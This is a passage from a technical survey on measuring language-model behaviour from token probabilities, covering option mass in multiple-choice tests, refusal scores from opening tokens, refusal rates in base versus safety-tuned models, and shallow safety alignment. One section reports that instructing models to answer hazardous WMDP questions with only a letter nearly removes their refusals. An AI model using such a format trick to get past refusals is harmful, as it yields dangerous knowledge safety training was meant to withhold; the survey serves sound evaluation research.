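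*Look at the Text* added Gemma 7B, whose first-token and written answers disagreed on 56.8% of MMLU questions. The model scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Its written answers also changed less when the options were reordered, with an entropy over repeated runs of 0.56 bits, compared with 0.87 for the first-token answers. For Mistral 7B v0.2, whose two kinds of answer disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, both entropies were 0.52 bits.

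Neither study includes base versions, so neither measures the error in comparing a base version with its tuned successor. But an error of 20 points in the tuned version alone could easily make helpful training look harmful. Both studies also tested old models, and many newer ones follow a requested format more closely.

### Option mass in newer models

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave two personality questionnaires to 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They turned reasoning off, varied the wording of the instructions, the questions and the option symbols, and recorded how much probability fell outside the five permitted ratings before they renormalised. They describe 10 to 15% as typical. On the larger questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, eight of the models were between 9.5% and 16.3%. The others differed widely:

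| Model | Probability outside the ratings |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 18.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 31.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 33.5% |

Suppose a rating has a renormalised probability of 0.80. At Qwen3 8B's average option mass, the model would eventually give that rating with a probability of about 0.80. At Ministral 3 8B's average option mass, that probability could be between 0.53 and 0.87, so a difference of a few points between the two models would be hard to interpret.

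Answers can also be unstable when the option mass is high. Qwen3 8B put almost all its probability on the ratings, but its answers differed by an average of 0.63 steps on the five-point scale between prompts with the same meaning.

Open-ended requests can produce an even wider range. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to choose a number. The probability of replying with a valid bare number ranged from 0.21 to nearly 1 across the instruction-tuned conditions kept for the main analysis.

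### Multiple choice can suppress a refusal

Even when option mass is close to 1, multiple-choice results can misrepresent normal use, because the format may change the model's behaviour. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) took factual questions that models got wrong in open form and asked them again as multiple choice. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option in at least three of four option orders for 60% of these questions, so it often recognised an answer that it had failed to produce. Llama 3.2 1B met the same standard for only 6%, little better than the 5% or so expected from random guessing among four options.

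Asking hazardous questions in multiple-choice form can remove refusals. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with reasoning disabled, on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They then asked the same questions in open form, without the answer options. Llama refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen about 1%. In multiple-choice form, both models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open form, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

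Llama switched from refusing to answering mainly because of the instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the options themselves. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. When the prompt listed the options but gave no instruction about the format, the token that usually opens a refusal had a probability of about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. It made no difference whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. With a sentence that only described the task as multiple choice, the probability of the refusal token was still 0.34 to 0.52.

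To look for a mechanism, they then disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, while the probability of the refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the rise in refusal probability was small, and the same test did not restore refusals in Qwen.

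If an instruction-tuned version and a safety-tuned version both follow the letter-only instruction, they may give similar letters even though one refuses the same questions in conversation. Asking each question in open form as well reveals this difference.

### What an "unknown" option measures

Adding an option such as "Cannot be determined" lets a model decline without leaving the list. But Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, shows that this option creates a different ambiguity, because a model may learn to choose it whenever it appears.

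Rath fine-tuned SmolLM2 1.7B on data in which 1 to 7% of the examples were refusals given as an option letter. He then tested the resulting models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that all have an answer. Without an "unknown" option, they scored 68 to 77%, compared with 76% for the original model. When he added "Cannot be determined" as a fifth option, they chose it on 63 to 95% of the questions, compared with 14% for the original model and 3% for a version fine-tuned without the refusals.

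This habit of declining to answer improves many bias scores. In BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes, some questions give no basis for choosing between two people, so "unknown" is correct, while others contain enough information to answer. A model that always declines gets full marks on the first kind. On the second kind, it avoids stereotypes but gives no useful answers. Another of Rath's models, trained on the outputs of a larger one, chose a person in only 60% of the answerable questions, compared with 99% for the original model. Its bias score appeared to improve by 20 points, but by less than 5 points among the questions where it chose a person.

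Option mass can't detect this, because "unknown" is one of the listed options. A study should therefore also report how often the model commits to a substantive answer. It should also check how much the original model's answers vary between repeated samples. When Rath sampled each model twice at a temperature of 0.3, the share of "unknown" answers that became stereotyped ones ranged from under 1% to 27% across models.

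Changes in the models' use of the "unknown" option also did not predict what they wrote freely. For two models trained on a larger model's outputs, only 2 to 3% of the stereotyped answers in open text came from questions on which the models had stopped choosing "unknown".

### Whole answers, forced openings and sampled text

*JET* (2026) scores the full text of each candidate answer instead of its letter, by calculating the probability of every token. This avoids the arbitrary letters, but adding up the log-probabilities favours short answers. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.10 scores −2.30, while an answer of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, scores −3.47. Averaging over tokens reverses the order, because the short answer still scores −2.30 but the long one scores −0.69. However, the average can favour long answers whose later tokens are easy to predict, as when the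 rest of a name follows from its first syllable.

Comparing the same answer in two versions of a model keeps its length constant, but length can still affect which answer appears to gain more. If tuning raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, a ten-token answer gains 1.0 and a two-token answer gains only 0.2, so the longer answer may become more probable than the shorter one.

Another approach is to start the model's reply with words such as "The answer is" and read the letter that follows. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) reports that this improved accuracy and calibration on four multiple-choice benchmarks. In the forecasting test by Guo and colleagues, starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median option mass above one half in all nine models they tested. The average AUC of the three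 Qwen3 models rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Their forecasts were still poor as probabilities, with a mean squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always predicting 50%.

A forced opening also gives a base version and its tuned successor the same place to answer, so *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* uses one to compare them. But it doesn't always work. Even with a forced opening, Mistral 7B Instruct gave the valid numbers a combined probability below 0.0001.

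In a safety comparison, the main danger of forcing an opening is that it skips the point where the model would refuse. In the invented example, the safety-tuned version begins with "I" 95% of the time. Starting its reply with "The answer is" discards those cases and may produce the same 0.80 for A as renormalisation. The researcher should also measure how likely each version is to write the opening without being forced. If the safety-tuned version would write it once in a thousand replies, the result describes a very unusual situation.

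The most direct method is to sample complete replies and classify them. This correctly counts refusals and answers that come later in the reply, and it works with closed models that don't return probabilities. For example, option probabilities were unavailable for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several reasoning models in *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning. However, estimating how often a model gives a rare answer takes thousands of samples.

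The classifier can introduce its own errors. On the survey replies in *My Answer is C*, simple text matching identified 55% of the answers correctly, while a model fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies identified 99%. Rath warns about programs that fall back on the first A, B or C anywhere in the text. For his worst-affected models, this fallback would have determined up to 91% of the answers, nearly always as A. A base version is especially likely to cause such errors because it may continue the question instead of answering it.

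### When direct likelihoods remain informative

Some tests of a model don't require it to answer a question. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities of paired sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". These two sentences contain the same words, so differences in length and word frequency largely cancel out. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of three 7-billion-parameter models gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability.

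| Implausible sentence | Mistral, base / tuned | Falcon, base / tuned | MPT, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, with two people swapped | 82 / 73 | 79 / 74 | 71 / 71 |
| Impossible, with a person and an object swapped | 95 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 93 / 93 |
| Unlikely, with a different object | 91 / 93 | 92 / 91 | 93 / 93 |

Instruction tuning changed most of these figures very little, though Mistral lost nine points on the hardest pairs. When Kauf and colleagues instead asked Mistral which of those sentences was more plausible, its accuracy rose from 63% before tuning to 84% after. Whether the training appears to harm or help Mistral therefore depends on the measure. Even after tuning, Falcon and MPT did no better than chance on any of the prompts, although their sentence probabilities were informative.

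In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 95 base and instruction-tuned models. They turned every option in ten multiple-choice datasets into a complete statement and tested whether the true statement had the highest average probability per token. Accuracy on this test rose slowly with model size and hardly changed with instruction tuning. Accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice prompts rose steeply with size, and it exceeded accuracy on the statement test at smaller sizes in tuned models than in base models.

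The form of the text mattered more than the use of probabilities. In a preliminary test on 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues scored each option by its probability as a continuation of the question and the list of options. These scores improved with model size about as fast as prompted answers did, while the statement scores improved slowly.

They conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its existing preferences into answers, and changes the preferences themselves much less. But they scored the statements as plain text, without a chat template, and the preferences may appear to change less because tuning has less effect on text of that kind. In the larger models, tuning increased Li's preference margins much more with the template than without it, which is consistent with this explanation. Scoring the same statements inside an assistant's turn would help to decide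 between the two explanations.

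## Measuring refusal in base and safety-tuned versions

Researchers often measure refusal from the first token of the assistant's turn. Chat models begin most refusals with the same few words, so researchers can use the probability of those words to estimate how likely a model is to refuse, without generating a reply. This works fairly well within one tuned model. Comparing versions is harder, because a base version may refuse in other words or begin ordinary replies with the words that chat models use to refuse.

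### A score from the opening tokens

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, defined a widely used score. They chose a set $R$ of tokens that typically open a model's refusals, added up their probabilities at the start of the reply, and took the log-odds:

$$s(x) = \ln \frac{\sum_{t \in R} p_t}{1 - \sum_{t \in R} p_t}$$

A score of zero means the refusal tokens have half of the total probability. In the invented example, with "I" as the only refusal token, the score is −4.60 for the base version, −3.89 for the instruction-tuned version and 2.94 for the safety-tuned version.

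For the Gemma, Yi, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, the set of refusal tokens contains only "I", which opens "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". For Qwen it also contains "As", from "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues tested only chat models and proposed the score as a more efficient alternative to generating and reading full replies. They also used it to choose prompts, dropping harmful ones that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above zero. Selecting prompts by the tuned version's score would exaggerate the gap between versions, because it would keep the prompts on which the tuned version's refusal tokens are likely.

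*Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the same formula with tokens such as "Sorry" and "I". *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes the need to list the tokens by hand as a drawback of such measures.

### Ordinary replies that begin with "I"

Epifantsev and colleagues checked the choice of refusal tokens against the models' open-ended answers to the hazardous WMDP questions. Llama 3.1 8B began the large majority of its refusals with "I", and Qwen3 8B began the large majority of its refusals with "I" or "As". Almost none of either model's other answers began with its refusal tokens. When Llama answered, it most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%).

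These were factual questions, though. A request for a cover letter or a diary entry invites a reply that begins with "I", and so does a question about the model itself. The error can also differ between versions. If a version refuses a share $r$ of requests, opens a share $h$ of its refusals with a listed token and opens a share $f$ of its other replies with one, the average probability of the listed tokens is

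$$P(R) = h\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose the base and safety-tuned versions both refuse 40% of requests. The tuned version starts 95% of its refusals and 1% of its other replies with "I", while the base version starts 30% of its refusals and 10% of its other replies that way. The average probability of "I" as the first token is then 0.39 in the tuned version and 0.18 in the base version, although they refuse equally often. A researcher can correct for this by labelling a sample of each version's replies to estimate $h$, the share of refusals that start with "I", and $f$, the share of other replies that do. If $P(R)$ is the average probability of "I", the refusal rate is $r = (P(R) - f)/(h - f)$, which gives 40% for both versions. This estimate becomes unstable when $h$ and $f$ are close.

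Measuring more of the reply's tokens can help, because the word that makes it a refusal often comes later. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows refusals by Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in which "sorry" is the third token and "cannot", or the start of "can't" or "don't", is the seventh. A reply that begins with "I'm sorry" could still go on to express sympathy instead of refusing.

Even a longer opening predicts refusal imperfectly. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by the log-probability of "I can't", adding the probabilities of the two token sequences that different apostrophes produce. About 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 replies begin with "I can't", but its log-probability separated refused from answered prompts with an AUC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample. This may be partly because the labels also counted replies that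 redirected the user or refused only part of a request.

### Different words in different models

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares the same two token lists for all its models. One has eight refusal tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "unable", and the other has eight compliance tokens, including "Sure", "Here" and "Step". This keeps the calculation the same, but the refusal list may still cover more of one model's refusals than another's. Comparing two lists also ignores all other tokens, as does renormalising over answer letters.

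A list of refusal phrases in one language misses refusals in another. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore lists both "I'm sorry" and "Samahani", a Swahili word for "sorry".

Newer training methods can remove the fixed opening. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to assess a request, identify any harmful intent, justify their judgement, refuse, and then redirect the user to something safe. To reduce needless refusals, they also trained the models to assess harmless requests in the same way and conclude that they should answer. Both kinds of reply therefore begin with an assessment, so the first token may be almost useless for predicting whether the model will refuse.

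### Whole phrases and sampled replies

Another method adds up the probabilities of whole refusal phrases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calculates

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The set $S$ includes "I cannot", "I'm not able" and "It is not ethical". Matching whole phrases avoids counting every reply that begins with "I", but it misses refusals worded differently. The set also contains "No,", which can begin a correct answer to a yes-or-no question.

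*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* warns that such sums favour short phrases. It instead uses the highest average log-probability per token among the phrases. This average can favour long phrases whose later tokens are easy to predict, as it can with whole answers to multiple-choice questions. A base version that can finish a refusal but rarely starts one will therefore seem more likely to refuse than it is.

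Generating replies and classifying them can detect a refusal in any wording that the classifier recognises. The simplest classifier looks for fixed phrases. Arditi and colleagues searched whole replies for twelve such phrases, and report that this misclassified some replies. One contained a refusal phrase but then gave harmful content, and another had no such phrase but corrected the false claim that the user wanted it to support. The researchers therefore also used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

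*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several model judges on the same replies and found that their verdicts were only moderately correlated. A comparison of base and safety-tuned versions should therefore use the same judges for both, preferably more than one, and people should check a sample of the verdicts. The labels should include a category for incoherent text, since a base version may neither refuse nor comply.

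### Refusals in base versions

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only after pretraining. The paper compared three pairs of models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B and its chat version, Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, and LLaMA 1 7B and Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on it. Each model was given 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and generated its replies by always choosing the most probable token. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase. On average, the base versions refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base versions were not producing refusal phrases at random.

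Each base model needed its own prompt format. Base Qwen worked with the chat template. Base Gemma mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense, so Kissane and colleagues replaced the role name "model" with "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they used only the labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". They left out Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, because it might have prompted the base model to act like one.

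Kissane and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned to refuse during pretraining. For Qwen and Gemma, their study of internal activations suggests that chat tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. They suggest that the refusals may come from ChatGPT output that leaked into the pretraining data, since both models are newer than ChatGPT. But LLaMA 1, which was trained on web text from before ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. For these two models, there was weaker internal evidence that tuning had strengthened the same mechanism.

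The 48% is a rough figure. Kissane and colleagues tested only three base versions and warn that small changes to the prompt can change the rate considerably. They also note that phrase matching may have missed some refusals. It can also count a reply as a refusal when the reply only claims not to understand the request.

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, also distorts the measured refusal rate. Suppose a base version refuses 15% of the time, always beginning with "I", and otherwise complies, beginning with one of seventeen other tokens that each have a probability of 5%. Under greedy decoding, it would begin with "I" and refuse every time.

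Refusal rates can depend heavily on the prompt. In a test reported in the discussion below the post, Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, and 100% when Vicuna's system prompt came first. Some of those refusals were claims of inability. The system prompt doesn't mention refusing, but it makes the text look like a transcript of a polite AI assistant, which may well refuse. Another commenter suggested that a base version would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

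Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, also built a separate template for each base version, choosing the one that gave the best output, and used the official chat template for each tuned version. They counted refusal phrases at the start of replies to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Version | Refused, harmful requests | Refused, harmless requests |
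|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 1% |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 99% | 1% |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 98% | 0% |

With 100 requests, the standard error of the 21% is about 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap between the base and tuned versions. The template could explain some of it, because Du and colleagues changed the format and the weights together. A crossed design would also run the tuned versions with the plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels and the base version with several other formats. The 21% isn't directly comparable with the 48% from Kissane and colleagues, who used different models and requests.

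### How much refusal to credit to safety training

In the study by Kissane and colleagues, the refusal rate after post-training was 90%, which is 42 percentage points above the base rate. That increase also includes the effect of differences in format. For the LLaMA pair, the base version also lacked Vicuna's system prompt, which raised Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100%.

The 42 points also combine the effects of ordinary instruction tuning and safety data. Lambert and colleagues' ablation is better evidence of what safety data add, because it removed only those data from one training stage.

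One objection to subtracting the base version's refusals at all is that they may be copied from earlier safety-tuned models. If the pretraining text included refusals by ChatGPT, the base version learned from another company's safety-tuned model. Commenters on the post also noted that Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, learned from synthetic text and instruction data, and that Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its corpus. On this view, neither "base" model shows what ordinary pretraining produces.

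A base version's tendency to refuse is real whether it came from ChatGPT, a novel or a filtered corpus. All of the base version's behaviour comes from its training text, and a user who runs it will see the refusals whatever their source. Post-training starts from the base version's weights, so it can't have created a tendency to refuse that they already had.

This reply is right if the question is what post-training changed in a particular model. The objection matters for a different claim, that learning from human writing is enough to make a model refuse. LLaMA 1 and Pythia are better evidence for that claim than Qwen or Gemma. Both refuse some requests, though Pythia's refusal rate with plain labels was low.

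### Divergence along a reply

A first-token score measures one position. To see where in a reply two versions differ, a researcher can give both the same request $x$ and the same fixed reply $y$, and calculate the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at each position $k$:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

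Both versions receive the same earlier tokens at every position, so differences in what they would have generated earlier can't affect the comparison. Averaging $D_k$ over many replies gives a curve over $k$.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used this method on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model, and compared the token probabilities that each base version and its safety-tuned successor assigned to those answers. In both families, the probabilities diverged much more over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. When the tuned versions wrote their own replies to the harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of them with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the tuned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

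Tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot even if it changes token probabilities at only a few positions. Suppose it raises the probability of a refusal opening from 0.01 to 0.95 and changes nothing else. The divergence is then 4.18 nats at the first position and zero at all later ones, but if that opening always leads to a refusal, the refusal rate rises from 1% to 95%.

The choice of reply text also affects the curve. The total divergence between two versions' complete replies is the sum of the average divergences at each position, but only if the replies come from the tuned version:

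$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\right) = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{y_{<k} \sim \pi_{\text{tuned}}}\left[D_k\right]$$

Qi and colleagues interpret their curve as showing that safety tuning concentrates most of its KL divergence in the first few tokens. But they measured it on harmful answers, which the tuned versions would rarely write, so the curve shows how the versions differ along those answers, and its values don't add up to the total divergence. An early peak also isn't unique to refusal, because tuning changes token probabilities on ordinary requests too. A study of safety training therefore needs a second curve for harmless requests.

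### Why the early tokens change most

Qi and colleagues also had the base versions continue from the first words of a refusal. A model judge rated 68.6% of Llama 2 7B's ordinary replies to the harmful requests as harmful, but only 2.1% to 16.4% of those that began with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base versions could evidently continue a refusal and mainly lacked the tendency to start one.

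In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the early peak to the gradient of the prediction loss. The derivative of this loss with respect to a logit is $p_i - y_i$, so training raises a correct token's logit strongly when the token's probability is low and hardly at all when that probability is near 1. Once the first words have established a refusal, the base version already predicts the rest well, so training on refusals changes those later predictions little.

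Lyu and colleagues' formal result assumes that, after some position, the base version gives every correct next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. At the start of training, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions with respect to the weights is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is an upper bound on how strongly the logits respond to the weights. They argue from this that both supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the probabilities of early tokens.

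Lyu and colleagues tested the theorem's assumption on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They consider probabilities around 0.5 high for open-ended text, because many wordings are possible. That is reasonable, but $\epsilon$ is then about 0.5, which makes the bound too loose to restrict anything. The theorem explains why updates should weaken later in a reply, but the measurements support only a milder effect than it assumes.

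This explanation also implies that divergence may be low late in a refusal because the base version already predicts that text well, leaving little for tuning to change.

### Decisions later in a reply

An early peak results from particular training data and reply formats, and other training can move it. Ma and colleagues asked models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct decisions on harmful and harmless conversations. They used the same format to compare each model before and after this training. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and gradually faded during the reply.

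Ma and colleagues also compared both the trained and untrained weights with what they call the base model, which is an already tuned model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Qwen3 8B) answering without the assessment format. Divergence from this model was high from the first token onward, even for the weights that had received no further training, so it includes a large effect of the prompt. Only the comparison between trained and untrained weights in the same format isolates what the reinforcement learning changed.

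For Llama with the rule-based reward, the average share of safe replies on five tests of multi-turn conversations rose from 66.3% before training to 90.4% after it. But the model is supposed to write the same opening label before every assessment, whether it will comply or refuse. A researcher who compared only the first token would probably see little of the improvement, and a refusal score based on "I" would be meaningless there.

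In this format, the natural place to compare probabilities is where the model chooses between complying and refusing. However, each version writes its own assessment first. Giving both versions the same assessment shows how training changed the final choice, but leaves out any change in the assessments. Sampling several assessments from each version and averaging the probability of refusal over them includes both effects. When there is no explicit decision to score, as in most base versions, researchers have to sample complete replies. These also show what the opening token can't, such as a refusal that turns into compliance or a polite first sentence followed by a refusal.

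## Sharper distributions after tuning, and whose text they are measured on

Post-training can make particular replies, such as refusals, more likely. It usually also concentrates the model's probability on fewer continuations, which by itself changes the probability of almost every token. If an answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.72, training may have favoured that answer, or it may have made likely answers more likely in general. Comparing the change with those in other answers helps distinguish these two effects.

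### A test for sharpening

Sharpening raises every probability to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}, \qquad \ln\frac{q_i}{q_j} = \alpha \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

This multiplies the log-odds between any two answers by the same factor. It has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$, so squaring the probabilities corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. The log-odds of one answer against all the others combined don't scale by that factor. For example, squaring the invented base distribution moves A's log-odds against all other answers from −0.41 to 1.13.

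| Next token | Base | Base, squared and renormalised | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.755 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.189 | 0.18 |
| "I" (opening a refusal) | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| All others | 0.39 | 0.055 | 0.08 |

Squaring nearly reproduces the instruction-tuned values for A and B, so these two values are no evidence that tuning changed the preference between them. But the refusal opening, "I", has a probability of 0.02, about forty times what squaring predicts. It also went from less likely than each of the thirteen minor tokens in the base version to more likely than each of the eight in the instruction-tuned version. Sharpening never changes the order of the tokens, so no value of $\alpha$ could produce this change in order.

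The same comparison works without guessing $\alpha$ in advance. A and B give a factor of 2.0, A and one of the eight minor tokens give 1.65, and A and "I" give 0.97, whereas pure sharpening would give the same factor for every pair. With more answers, a researcher can plot the tuned version's log-odds against the base version's and fit a line. The slope estimates the overall change of scale, and answers far from the line may reflect a changed preference.

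When a question has only two answers and tuning keeps their order, some sharpening factor always fits, so one such question can't distinguish sharpening from a new preference, but many can. Suppose the base version favours A by 2:1 on half of the questions and B by 2:1 on the other half. Sharpening that squares these ratios gives 4:1 for A on the first half and 4:1 for B on the second. A new preference that adds 0.69 to A's log-odds on every question gives 4:1 for A on the first half and 1:1 on the second.

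*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested whether changing the temperature could replace fine-tuning that teaches models to produce valid outputs in the right proportions. No temperature let the original models match the fine-tuned ones on both validity and fit to those proportions. The original Qwen3-0.6B produced at most 9.5% valid outputs at any temperature. Changing the temperature can't help much when the model ranks the desired outputs low.

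### Sharpening complete replies

A model's distribution can also become sharper over complete replies, which differs from becoming sharper at each token. Suppose a base version complies with a request 60% of the time, in ten equally likely wordings that all start with the same token, and refuses 40% of the time, always in the same words. Squaring and renormalizing the first-token probabilities gives 69% compliance and 31% refusal. Doing the same to the probabilities of complete replies gives 18% compliance and 82% refusal, because the refusal had a probability of 40% and each compliant wording only 6%.

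Sharpening the distribution over complete replies can therefore reverse the order of two first tokens. In the invented example, the rise of "I" rules out sharpening at that position, but a researcher would need the probabilities of whole replies to rule out sharpening over complete replies. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes power sampling, a method that approximately samples from the sharpened distribution over complete replies without changing the weights. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model towards that distribution instead. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the distribution concentrates on the most likely reply.

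### What a reward changes besides scale

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is the original distribution reweighted by reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets $\pi_0$ as a prior and the exponential as evidence.

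Sharpening multiplies the original log-odds between two replies, whereas a reward adds an amount that can differ for every pair. A reward can therefore reverse which of two complete replies is more probable, which sharpening can't do.

Sharpening is the special case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability. Substituting $r = \ln \pi_0$ gives a distribution proportional to $\pi_0^{1+1/\beta}$, so $\beta = 1$ squares the original probabilities. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* also simulates sharpening within the reward framework, to compare it with task rewards under the same conditions. The general formula can fit almost any tuned distribution exactly with some choice of reward, so a good fit is not evidence about how training worked. The sharpening formula has only one adjustable number, $\beta$, so data can contradict it.

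Training on a reward can also narrow a distribution without sharpening the choice among good replies. Suppose the original model gives one correct solution a probability of 1% and another 0.01%, and all its other replies are wrong. If training rewards both solutions equally and removes the wrong replies, the solutions end up at about 99% and 1%. Entropy falls sharply, but the ratio between the solutions is still 100:1, whereas squaring the probabilities would have made it 10,000:1.

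*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss of diversity comes from the objective itself. With a weak KL penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the optimum tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region, whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL. Changing the optimisation algorithm doesn't help, but rescaling the rewards does.

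Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly increases how often a model gives answers it could already produce. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Polaris-4B-Preview with Qwen3-4B, the model it was trained from using reinforcement learning. Taking more samples at one temperature narrowed the gap between them but never closed it. When the researchers combined samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, Qwen3-4B solved about as many problems at least once as Polaris did. But a single sample from Polaris was still much more likely to be right, so the two distributions differed.

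### Entropy and the branching factor

Researchers usually measure how concentrated a distribution is by its entropy, which doesn't show what caused the concentration. The squared base distribution and the instruction-tuned one have similar entropies, 0.83 and 0.99 nats, but their probabilities for a refusal differ by a factor of about forty.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a more intuitive form of entropy called the branching factor. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token over replies $Y$ of length $N$:

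$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

A branching factor of 3 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. At the single position in the invented example, the branching factor is 8.2 for the base version and 2.7 for the instruction-tuned version. Differences multiply over a reply, so halving the branching factor over 20 tokens divides the effective number of replies by about a million.

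Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories, with 50 samples per prompt. Tuning typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5. At the start of replies, the branching factor sometimes fell by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Such low values help explain why sampling settings affect tuned versions less, since there are few plausible tokens for a threshold to remove.

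Yang and colleagues sampled with a top-p threshold of 0.9 and computed entropy from only the tokens it kept. In the invented example, this threshold lowers the branching factors to 6.2 and 1.6, so the ratio between them rises from 3.0 to 3.8. Yang and colleagues also used chat templates for the tuned versions only, and measured each version on its own samples. The reduction they report therefore combines the effects of changes in the weights, the prompt format and the text.

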